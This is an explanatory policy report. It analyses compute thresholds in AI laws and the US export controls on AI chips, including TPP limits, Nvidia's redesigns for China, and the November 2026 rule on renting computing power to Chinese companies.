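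*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of their thresholds accounts for the compute a model uses when it runs. This gap matters most for models below the threshold. The EU requires an evaluation of models above its threshold, and testers can let those models reason at length, but a model below it may never get that evaluation unless the Commission designates it.

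#### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt problems and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use it to produce reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

The EU's compute total treats every operation alike, whether it went into pre-training or into reinforcement learning, such as practice on mathematics problems. If the two add different amounts of capability per operation, models with the same total but a different mix will differ in capability. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 points a year afterwards, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.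 Reinforcement learning can't explain the whole increase, because it began some months before the first of these models came out.

#### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, and the small model can keep much of the larger one's ability. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation by itself spreads existing capabilities to smaller models without extending what the most capable models can do. A compute threshold may therefore cover the first model with a dangerous capability but miss the smaller models distilled from it.

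#### Specialised models

Governments have set lower thresholds for models trained on biological data, but they have no agreed way of choosing them. The 2023 US order set its biological threshold a thousand times below its general one. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies set its biological threshold only ten times lower. It prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the models are trained mainly on biological sequences (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*).

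### Parameters compared with compute

Suppose a developer trains a sparse model (a mixture of experts) with 2 trillion total and 60 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 60 billion × 30 trillion = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would meet a threshold of 2 trillion parameters but use only about a ninth of the compute needed to meet a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model would meet the compute threshold but have only a fifth of the parameters needed to meet the size threshold. It would probably be more capable than the sparse model, because it uses eleven times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues, using figures from earlier research, estimate that sparse designs get only about twice as much out of each operation.

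The main weakness of parameter count as a measure of capability is that training does not change it. A model has as many parameters before training, when it can do nothing, as it has afterward. Small models have also improved a great deal. In MIRI's data, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the Korean model EXAONE 4.0 reached the same band of benchmark scores in 2025 as Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, which is more than 300 times larger, had in 2024. Tuning to the benchmarks may explain part of that improvement.

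Parameter counts are easy to check on open-weight models, but they make more sense as a second test than as a measure of danger, because they can cover models that a compute test would miss.

### Other tests, and the case for a rough filter

The main objections to compute thresholds date back to at least 2024, when the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Evidence since then mostly supports her account of that link. Whether her conclusion about thresholds follows depends on what the threshold is for and what could replace it.

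When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), compares the quantities a threshold could use by when each becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

Testers can't measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and experts don't agree on which tests to trust. The results also depend on how much computing the testers let the model use. Users can be counted only after the model is in use, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many there are. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people a faulty model would affect, but a model with few users could still help one of them make a weapon.

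Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size. A headcount test could miss Anthropic and OpenAI, which have few employees by the standards of large businesses, and would cover big firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. DeepSeek also showed that a small company can build an influential model. California's revenue test avoids some of these problems because it applies only to companies with models above 10^26 FLOP.

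Combining tests helps, but the result depends on how a law joins them. If a model must meet both a compute test and a revenue or cost test, the law covers fewer harmless models but still omits every dangerous model that the compute test misses. If either test is enough, as with compute or designation in the EU, the law can cover some of those dangerous models, but it also covers more harmless ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that a test with many qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applies to them.

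Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. In principle, this measure would correct for the erosion of a fixed threshold as algorithms improve. But estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 2-fold to more than 20-fold, so a company and a regulator could calculate very different totals for the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone" and may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. This is also the best reply to Hooker, because a filter need not be exact if closer review can correct many of its mistakes. The reply is weaker for models that the filter misses, because nobody reviews them unless the law covers them in some other way. It does not justify a cap at all, since a cap stops a training run before anyone can test the model and allows every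 run below it.

Even a rough filter needs updating, and there are good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to examine only the leading models. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if the aim is to keep covering a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, until the necessary chips are too few for anyone to monitor. No single compute figure can serve both aims. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

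## The performance limits that decide which chips need an export licence

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends mainly on its peak speed and its peak speed per square millimetre of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first set performance limits for AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed below them. BIS has since revised the limits and extended its controls to the memory, machines and factories that Chinese companies would need to make their own chips.

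### How BIS measures a chip

AI chips come under entry 3A090 of the US control list. BIS measures their speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on data sheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is the advertised speed. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, usually 8 or 16 bits.

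Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) excludes that shortcut, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore

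1,979 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the chip runs half as fast, but its TPP is the same. If a chip's number formats give different TPP values, the highest one counts. TPP adjusts for precision, unlike the EU's count of training compute. It also measures peak performance, so it does not fall when a chip runs more slowly in practice.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the 12 million TPP limit in a new rule on data centres with about 750 H100s. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, close to the calculated figure.

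Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon with older, flat transistors.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
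|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip is covered if it fits any one row. The H100's TPP is more than three times 4,800, so it belongs in class a whatever its density. These limits date from October 2023, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the latest chip rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to them.

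The density limits cover some smaller chips with a TPP below 4,800. Suppose a company split a design like Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but its density would still be about 6.0, which puts it in class a. Splitting the design into four would avoid the limits, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and no class starts below 1,600. A buyer would then need 13 of these chips to match the peak speed of one H100, along with the boards, cables and electricity to run them.

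A designer can also stay within the limits by making a chip very large. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 falls outside every class if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 2,937 square millimetres of modern silicon. That is over three and a half times the H100's area for 30% of its speed. The rule therefore allows a good deal of computing power without a licence, but makes it expensive.

Gaming chips and others not intended for data centres are outside the entry if their TPP is under 4,800. For faster gaming chips, and for data-centre chips in class b, an exporter can notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. According to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023), the government then has 25 days to decide whether a sale to China needs a licence. BIS reviews most licence applications for China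 under a presumption of denial.

### Nvidia's redesigns

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if its speed multiplied by its bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 just met both limits, at 4,992 and exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

BIS included the second test because large training runs spread a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow connections leave the chips idle. But because the rule covered only chips that met both tests, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing only the connections. It launched the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip bandwidth cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, an H100 with the same cut, both with the same TPP as the originals.

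Developers could make up for much of the lost bandwidth by arranging the work so that chips exchanged less data or kept calculating while the data travelled. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In the preamble to a later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said, without naming them, that it had learned of chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had restricted.

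In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the bandwidth test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control at once. It added performance density to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials defended bringing in the 2022 rule quickly by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. By the same reasoning, the year BIS took to correct the rule was a serious gap, because A800 and H800 sales remained legal during it.

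Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used the same die as the H100 with much of its computing circuitry switched off. This lowered the chip's TPP but left the die area unchanged, so its performance density fell too.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Licence for China under 2022 limits | Class under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Yes | a |
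| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | No | a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Yes | a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | No | a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | No | None |

The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which class b begins for a chip of its density. Its density of 2.9 is also below the 3.2 at which the other part of class b begins. On a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the same chip would have reached that density and needed a licence.

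The new limits did not cover memory, and the H20 could read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. To generate each token of text, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP and was a poor choice for training large models, but it could compete with the H100 at running them. This ability became more valuable as developers moved to reasoning models, which generate far more text for each answer.

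In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth, to China. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government set this requirement in a notice to the company and did not change the limits in entry 3A090. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell.

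The government reversed its position three months later. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured the company they would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The licence requirement remained, so officials could again refuse applications without writing a new rule.

BIS has since set a written limit on memory bandwidth. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened case-by-case review to chips such as Nvidia's H200, requires a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a TPP below 21,000.

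### Memory, machines and foundries

A limit on finished chips stops a Chinese company from buying an H100 but not from designing an equivalent. The company could then have the chip made in China with foreign machines and memory, or order it from a foreign factory without revealing how fast it is. BIS has added controls on the machines, the memory and orders from foreign factories.

#### High-bandwidth memory

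AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A few South Korean and American companies make nearly all of it. In December 2024 BIS created class 3A090.c for HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. A stack that delivered 800 gigabytes per second from a package of 110 square millimetres would provide about 7.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so exporting it to China would require a licence.

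The memory control exempts HBM already packaged with a processor if processing is the package's main function. BIS judges such a package by its TPP and density instead. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to import HBM for its own processors, but until April 2025 it could buy the same kind of memory inside an H20 without a licence.

#### Chipmaking machines

The October 2022 rule already covered some equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required Americans to get a licence to support certain kinds of chip production in China, even if they exported nothing. BIS added more machines to the controls in 2023 and December 2024.

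Much of the equipment is made outside the United States, as are Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS controls these products through foreign direct product rules, which give it authority over an item made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment. It has applied such a rule to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The December 2024 changes extended the approach to chipmaking machines, including foreign machines that contain a chip made with American technology.

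Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that BIS applied this in two ways. Certain advanced machines need a licence for any customer in China. Nearly all other listed machines need one only if they are going to particular factories that BIS has linked to advanced chip production. Exporters must presume that a machine contains an American chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS exempted machines shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and a number of other countries, and left those governments to apply their own controls, so Mondaq's conclusion that the rules touch virtually every chipmaking machine in the world overstates their practical effect.

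#### Foundries

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know whether a design exceeds the limits. Its contract can forbid it from analysing the customer's files, and a chip's performance is hard to work out even with them. Another company may also do the packaging, which can combine several modest dies into one fast chip.

BIS first tried to address this with warning signs. From October 2023, a foundry had to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and that Chinese buyers were placing orders through shell companies.

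In January 2025 it reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that a processor made with roughly 16-nanometre or newer technology is a class a chip for data centres, and so needs a licence, unless one of these conditions applies:

- A designer that BIS has approved, or one that meets its conditions for authorised status, vouches for the chip's TPP and density.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
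- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

The allowance for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Foundries can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors their process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres could have up to 25 billion transistors and would pass, while a die of 400 square millimetres could have up to 40 billion and would not. For comparison, the H100 has 80 billion transistors.

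Transistor count is a cruder measure of an AI chip than TPP, and many large chips have nothing to do with AI. But a foundry can check transistor count without trusting the customer, which it cannot do with TPP. The approval scheme has been slow to start. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April to 31 December 2026. In November, BIS withdrew the transistor-count conditions for designers based in or owned from China and some other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

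### The military case for the limits

BIS gives mostly military reasons for the controls. When it announced the 2022 rule, it cited advanced weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), faster and more accurate military decisions, and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* (2024) adds radar, electronic warfare and the surveillance of citizens.

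Most buyers of AI chips in China are ordinary companies. BIS restricts sales even to them because of what it calls China's strategy of military-civil fusion, under which advances in civilian industry are supposed to benefit the armed forces. A chip sold to an internet company could therefore serve the military later, which makes it hard to tell harmless customers from dangerous ones.

Some of the stated reasons for the chip controls resemble those behind the laws on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) warns that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. Chip controls address this danger only in the countries they cover, so an American developer can still buy as many H100s as it likes and train the same kind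 of model.

The controls also have an openly competitive aim. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* recounts a 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who said the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he now wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

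A fixed limit on chips suits that aim because it leaves foreign buyers further behind as the best chips improve. The H100 had 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and Nvidia's later B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, has 15 times the H20's. Fixed compute thresholds for models have a different effect, since over time they cover models that are weaker relative to the frontier.

### Nvidia's argument about the Chinese market

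Nvidia argues that the controls give up a huge market without keeping AI out of China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. In his view, Chinese companies that cannot get American chips buy domestic ones, and those chips improve with the buyers' money and engineering help. Programmers then write software for Chinese hardware instead of Nvidia's, which would also help companies such as Huawei win customers in other countries. The United States would lose revenue for research and, eventually, influence over the technology that other countries use.

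A member of Congress passed on to BIS a company's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. In its 2023 rule, BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls that only one country applies and wanted to keep them as narrow as its security aims allowed.

BIS's foreign direct product rule also covers chips from non-Chinese competitors, and BIS maintains that making a chip that exceeds the limits without American technology is extremely hard. A company in Taiwan or South Korea therefore can't simply take over the sales that Nvidia loses.

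BIS responds to the argument about Chinese substitutes by saying that China's leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades and would have kept funding one even if Nvidia had kept selling freely. This is true, but it answers only part of the argument. Chinese companies could have gone on buying better foreign chips despite their government's goal, but a ban forces them to buy domestic ones. BIS itself described in 2024 how China had responded to the restrictions on chipmaking equipment by funding research, building more facilities and supporting domestic toolmakers.

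To make competitive chips, Chinese manufacturers need advanced machines and high-bandwidth memory as well as demand, so the controls on those two inputs matter a great deal to this dispute. If the controls work, Chinese manufacturers can't make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's, even though they gain the sales it loses. But if they can get the machines and memory anyway, the chip limits give them a protected market.

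American officials have since adopted part of Nvidia's case. When BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). That benefit depends on China wanting the chips. The same week, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported a remark by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200. If he was right, lifting a restriction may not win back the market. Nvidia's supporters can reply that years of changing American rules gave Beijing good reason not to depend on an American supplier.

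## Chips that Chinese firms rent or obtain through third countries

Export rules apply when a chip moves to another country or changes hands. A Chinese company can use an American chip without either happening by renting time on it in a foreign data centre. It sends its data and code over a network and receives the finished model the same way. It can also get chips through a buyer in a third country. The United States first responded by capping the computing power each country could import, but never enforced the caps. Since November 2026, it has limited how much computing power foreign data centres can provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

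### How the gap arose

From late 2023, suppliers needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips would be used elsewhere. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, ChinaTalk reports.

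Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips appeared to be able to rent them legally. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. A Malaysian company could buy chips without a licence and rent them to these Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all rose into the top ten importers of advanced American chips.

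Diversion exploits the same difference between countries. A trader buys chips where no licence is required, then illegally resells them to a buyer in China. The American seller may see only an ordinary delivery to Singapore. Intermediaries can also hide who is renting chips. US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy nothing. All other countries were in the middle group,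 including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave each country in the middle group a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the ceiling was equivalent to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

or about 22,000 of the faster B200s. There were ways around the ceiling. A customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A company from a middle-group country that passed a BIS review of its security and compliance could get more than six times its country's whole allowance.

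Such a ceiling limits both renting and diversion, without anyone having to identify the final user. A country that has imported 50,000 chips can't rent out or lose more than 50,000. By ChinaTalk's count, data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026. That is seven times the two countries' combined three-year ceilings, although approved operators could have exceeded them.

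However, the ceiling restricted a hospital in India as much as a data centre serving ByteDance. India had the same basic allowance as Luxembourg. Hughes Hubbard & Reed noted that companies without BIS approval would have had to race one another for their country's quota. Poland was in a lower group than Germany, although both belong to the EU and NATO.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one. In the meantime, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres that use more than 10 megawatts of power. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

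### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It focuses on customers more than countries. Anyone who supplies advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will decide applications case by case but has not published the factors it will consider.

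The supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Even without that presumption, "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

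According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also applies when a data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company, or merely provides models to one. The data centre's operator may therefore have to ask a customer in Singapore, for example, what it does for its own customers, and existing contracts may not require the customer to answer.

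The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a German company buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them, totalling 15.8 million TPP, to a Chinese company. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the German company needs a licence. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original import.

#### Counting linked data centres

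BIS adds up the TPP that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two such sites. Linked data centers are sites connected physically or digitally so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.

BIS has not made clear whether an operator must also add up the computing power it provides to separate customers. If twenty Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, none exceeds the limit alone, but together they rent 2,000 chips, or about 31.7 million TPP. If BIS counts each customer separately, a large data centre could serve many small Chinese companies without a licence.

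#### The exception for recommender systems

The data-centre rule exempts computing power that a company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS the customer's name and the amount of computing power, and describe the checks it made, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

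ByteDance could benefit a great deal because it recommends videos to its users. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model. Unless BIS can check what the chips are doing, it has to rely on what the customer says about their use and on the supplier's checks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading could create a very large loophole.

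#### The deadline for existing customers

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", but BIS has not explained what happens to one that applied on time and is still waiting for a decision.

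ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year and that the agency has become much slower at processing licences. Delays could therefore cut off a Chinese customer even if officials never refuse a licence.

### What 12 million TPP allows

The limit is just below the combined TPP of 758 H100s. In Nvidia's newer hardware, it is just below 334 B200s, or between four and five full racks of 72 B200s each. To convert it into training compute, divide by 16 to get the peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, close to what Meta achieved with Llama, the chips would perform 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform

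3.0 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

They would need about 386 days to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time if utilisation stayed the same.

| Training run | Compute | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 4 days | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training only | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 374 days | 187 days |
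| EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| Largest released Chinese model, October 2026 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| California's threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

A Chinese company can therefore rent, without a licence, enough computing power to train small models, fine-tune larger ones and run research experiments. It could also train a model like DeepSeek's, but the model might be out of date by the time training finished. The cluster of H800s that trained DeepSeek's earlier V3 model would be 2.7 times over the limit.

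The limit also allows a fair amount of ordinary use. A model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes about 98 billion FLOP to produce a token. If the chips ran at only a tenth of their peak speed because memory access often held them up, they could still produce about 66 billion tokens a day, enough for 6.6 million people using 10,000 tokens each per day. A service with a hundred million such users would exceed the limit many times over.

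Because the limit applies to speed, a customer can rent 750 H100s indefinitely. It might also rent 700 from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000. It could use them for separate experiments, but connecting them for one large training run would probably make the sites count as "linked data centers" and put them over the limit.

The limit will also become less strict as algorithms improve, unless BIS lowers it. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain each year, 758 H100s will be able to do a year from now what takes about 4,500 today.

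### Where the data centre is and who owns it

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. It will judge applications partly by how well each country runs its own export controls and cooperates with American enforcement. It can also add more countries to the list.

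A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence under the country requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips, their destination and the companies involved. But the buyer still needs a licence if it provides too much computing power to Chinese customers.

The BIS rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips in data centres in the United States.

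| Data centre with 20,000 H100s | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Licence needed because of the customer? | Licence needed because of the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor | 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor | None | No | Yes |
| American-owned, in Johor | 5,000 | Yes | No, but monthly reports |
| German-owned, in Frankfurt | 5,000 | Yes | No |
| German-owned, in Frankfurt | 500 | No | No |
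| American-owned, in Virginia | 5,000 | No | No |

The Virginia case is hard to reconcile with the rule's aim, because a model trained there is as useful to a Chinese company as one trained in Johor. American authorities can investigate a domestic operator more easily than a foreign one, but that helps only if they know what to look for. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point and asks whether Chinese developers will start renting chips in Virginia before then.

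### Objections to the rule

Most practical complaints are about the cost of the checks. A data centre with thousands of customers has to find out who owns each one, what it does for others and how much TPP it can use. The TPP figure can change from hour to hour because cloud companies move work between sites. Companies in allied countries bear these costs even if they have never knowingly served a Chinese customer, though the supplier needs a licence only if the limit or one of the country requirements applies.

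The rule is stricter for some American partners than for others. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the United Arab Emirates also needs licences for most advanced chips, but that BIS reviews its applications under a presumption of approval. BIS reviews Singapore's applications case by case, without that presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that a related change could immediately disrupt chip designers in Israel, who can't qualify for authorised status and now need individual approval from BIS.

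Another objection is that customers will switch to other suppliers. A Malaysian data centre that depends on Chinese tenants could replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, which would give companies such as Huawei the foreign customers that Nvidia warns about. The data centre could not avoid the rule by buying foreign servers that contain covered American chips, because BIS controls those chips too. How much business moves to Chinese manufacturers will depend on how many chips they can spare for export.

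The new rule is still much less burdensome for ordinary buyers than the Diffusion Rule. An Indian company with no Chinese customers can buy as many chips as it can afford without using up a national quota. But BIS gives up a simple count of chips per country and has to rely on suppliers to find out who is using them.

#### The dispute over past rentals

BIS maintains that some rentals were already illegal. On its reading of the 2023 rule, a supplier needed a licence if a Chinese company had remote use of more than 50% of a data centre's total computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

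The two tests cover different cases. A Chinese company renting 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s has 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit but more than half the data centre's total. A company renting 4,000 of 10,000 H100s has less than half the total but more than five times the new limit.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. These claims are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules. Companies now have to decide whether to report deals they had good reason to think were lawful.

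### Bills in Congress

BIS may also lack the power to enforce all of the new rule. The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' access to American chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

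BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed the extra power. BIS's best defence is that the rule controls chips and servers, which existing law clearly covers, and that rentals matter only as evidence of how that hardware is used. This argument is strongest when a supplier is about to ship new chips, and weaker when an operator bought its chips years ago and has only signed a new customer.

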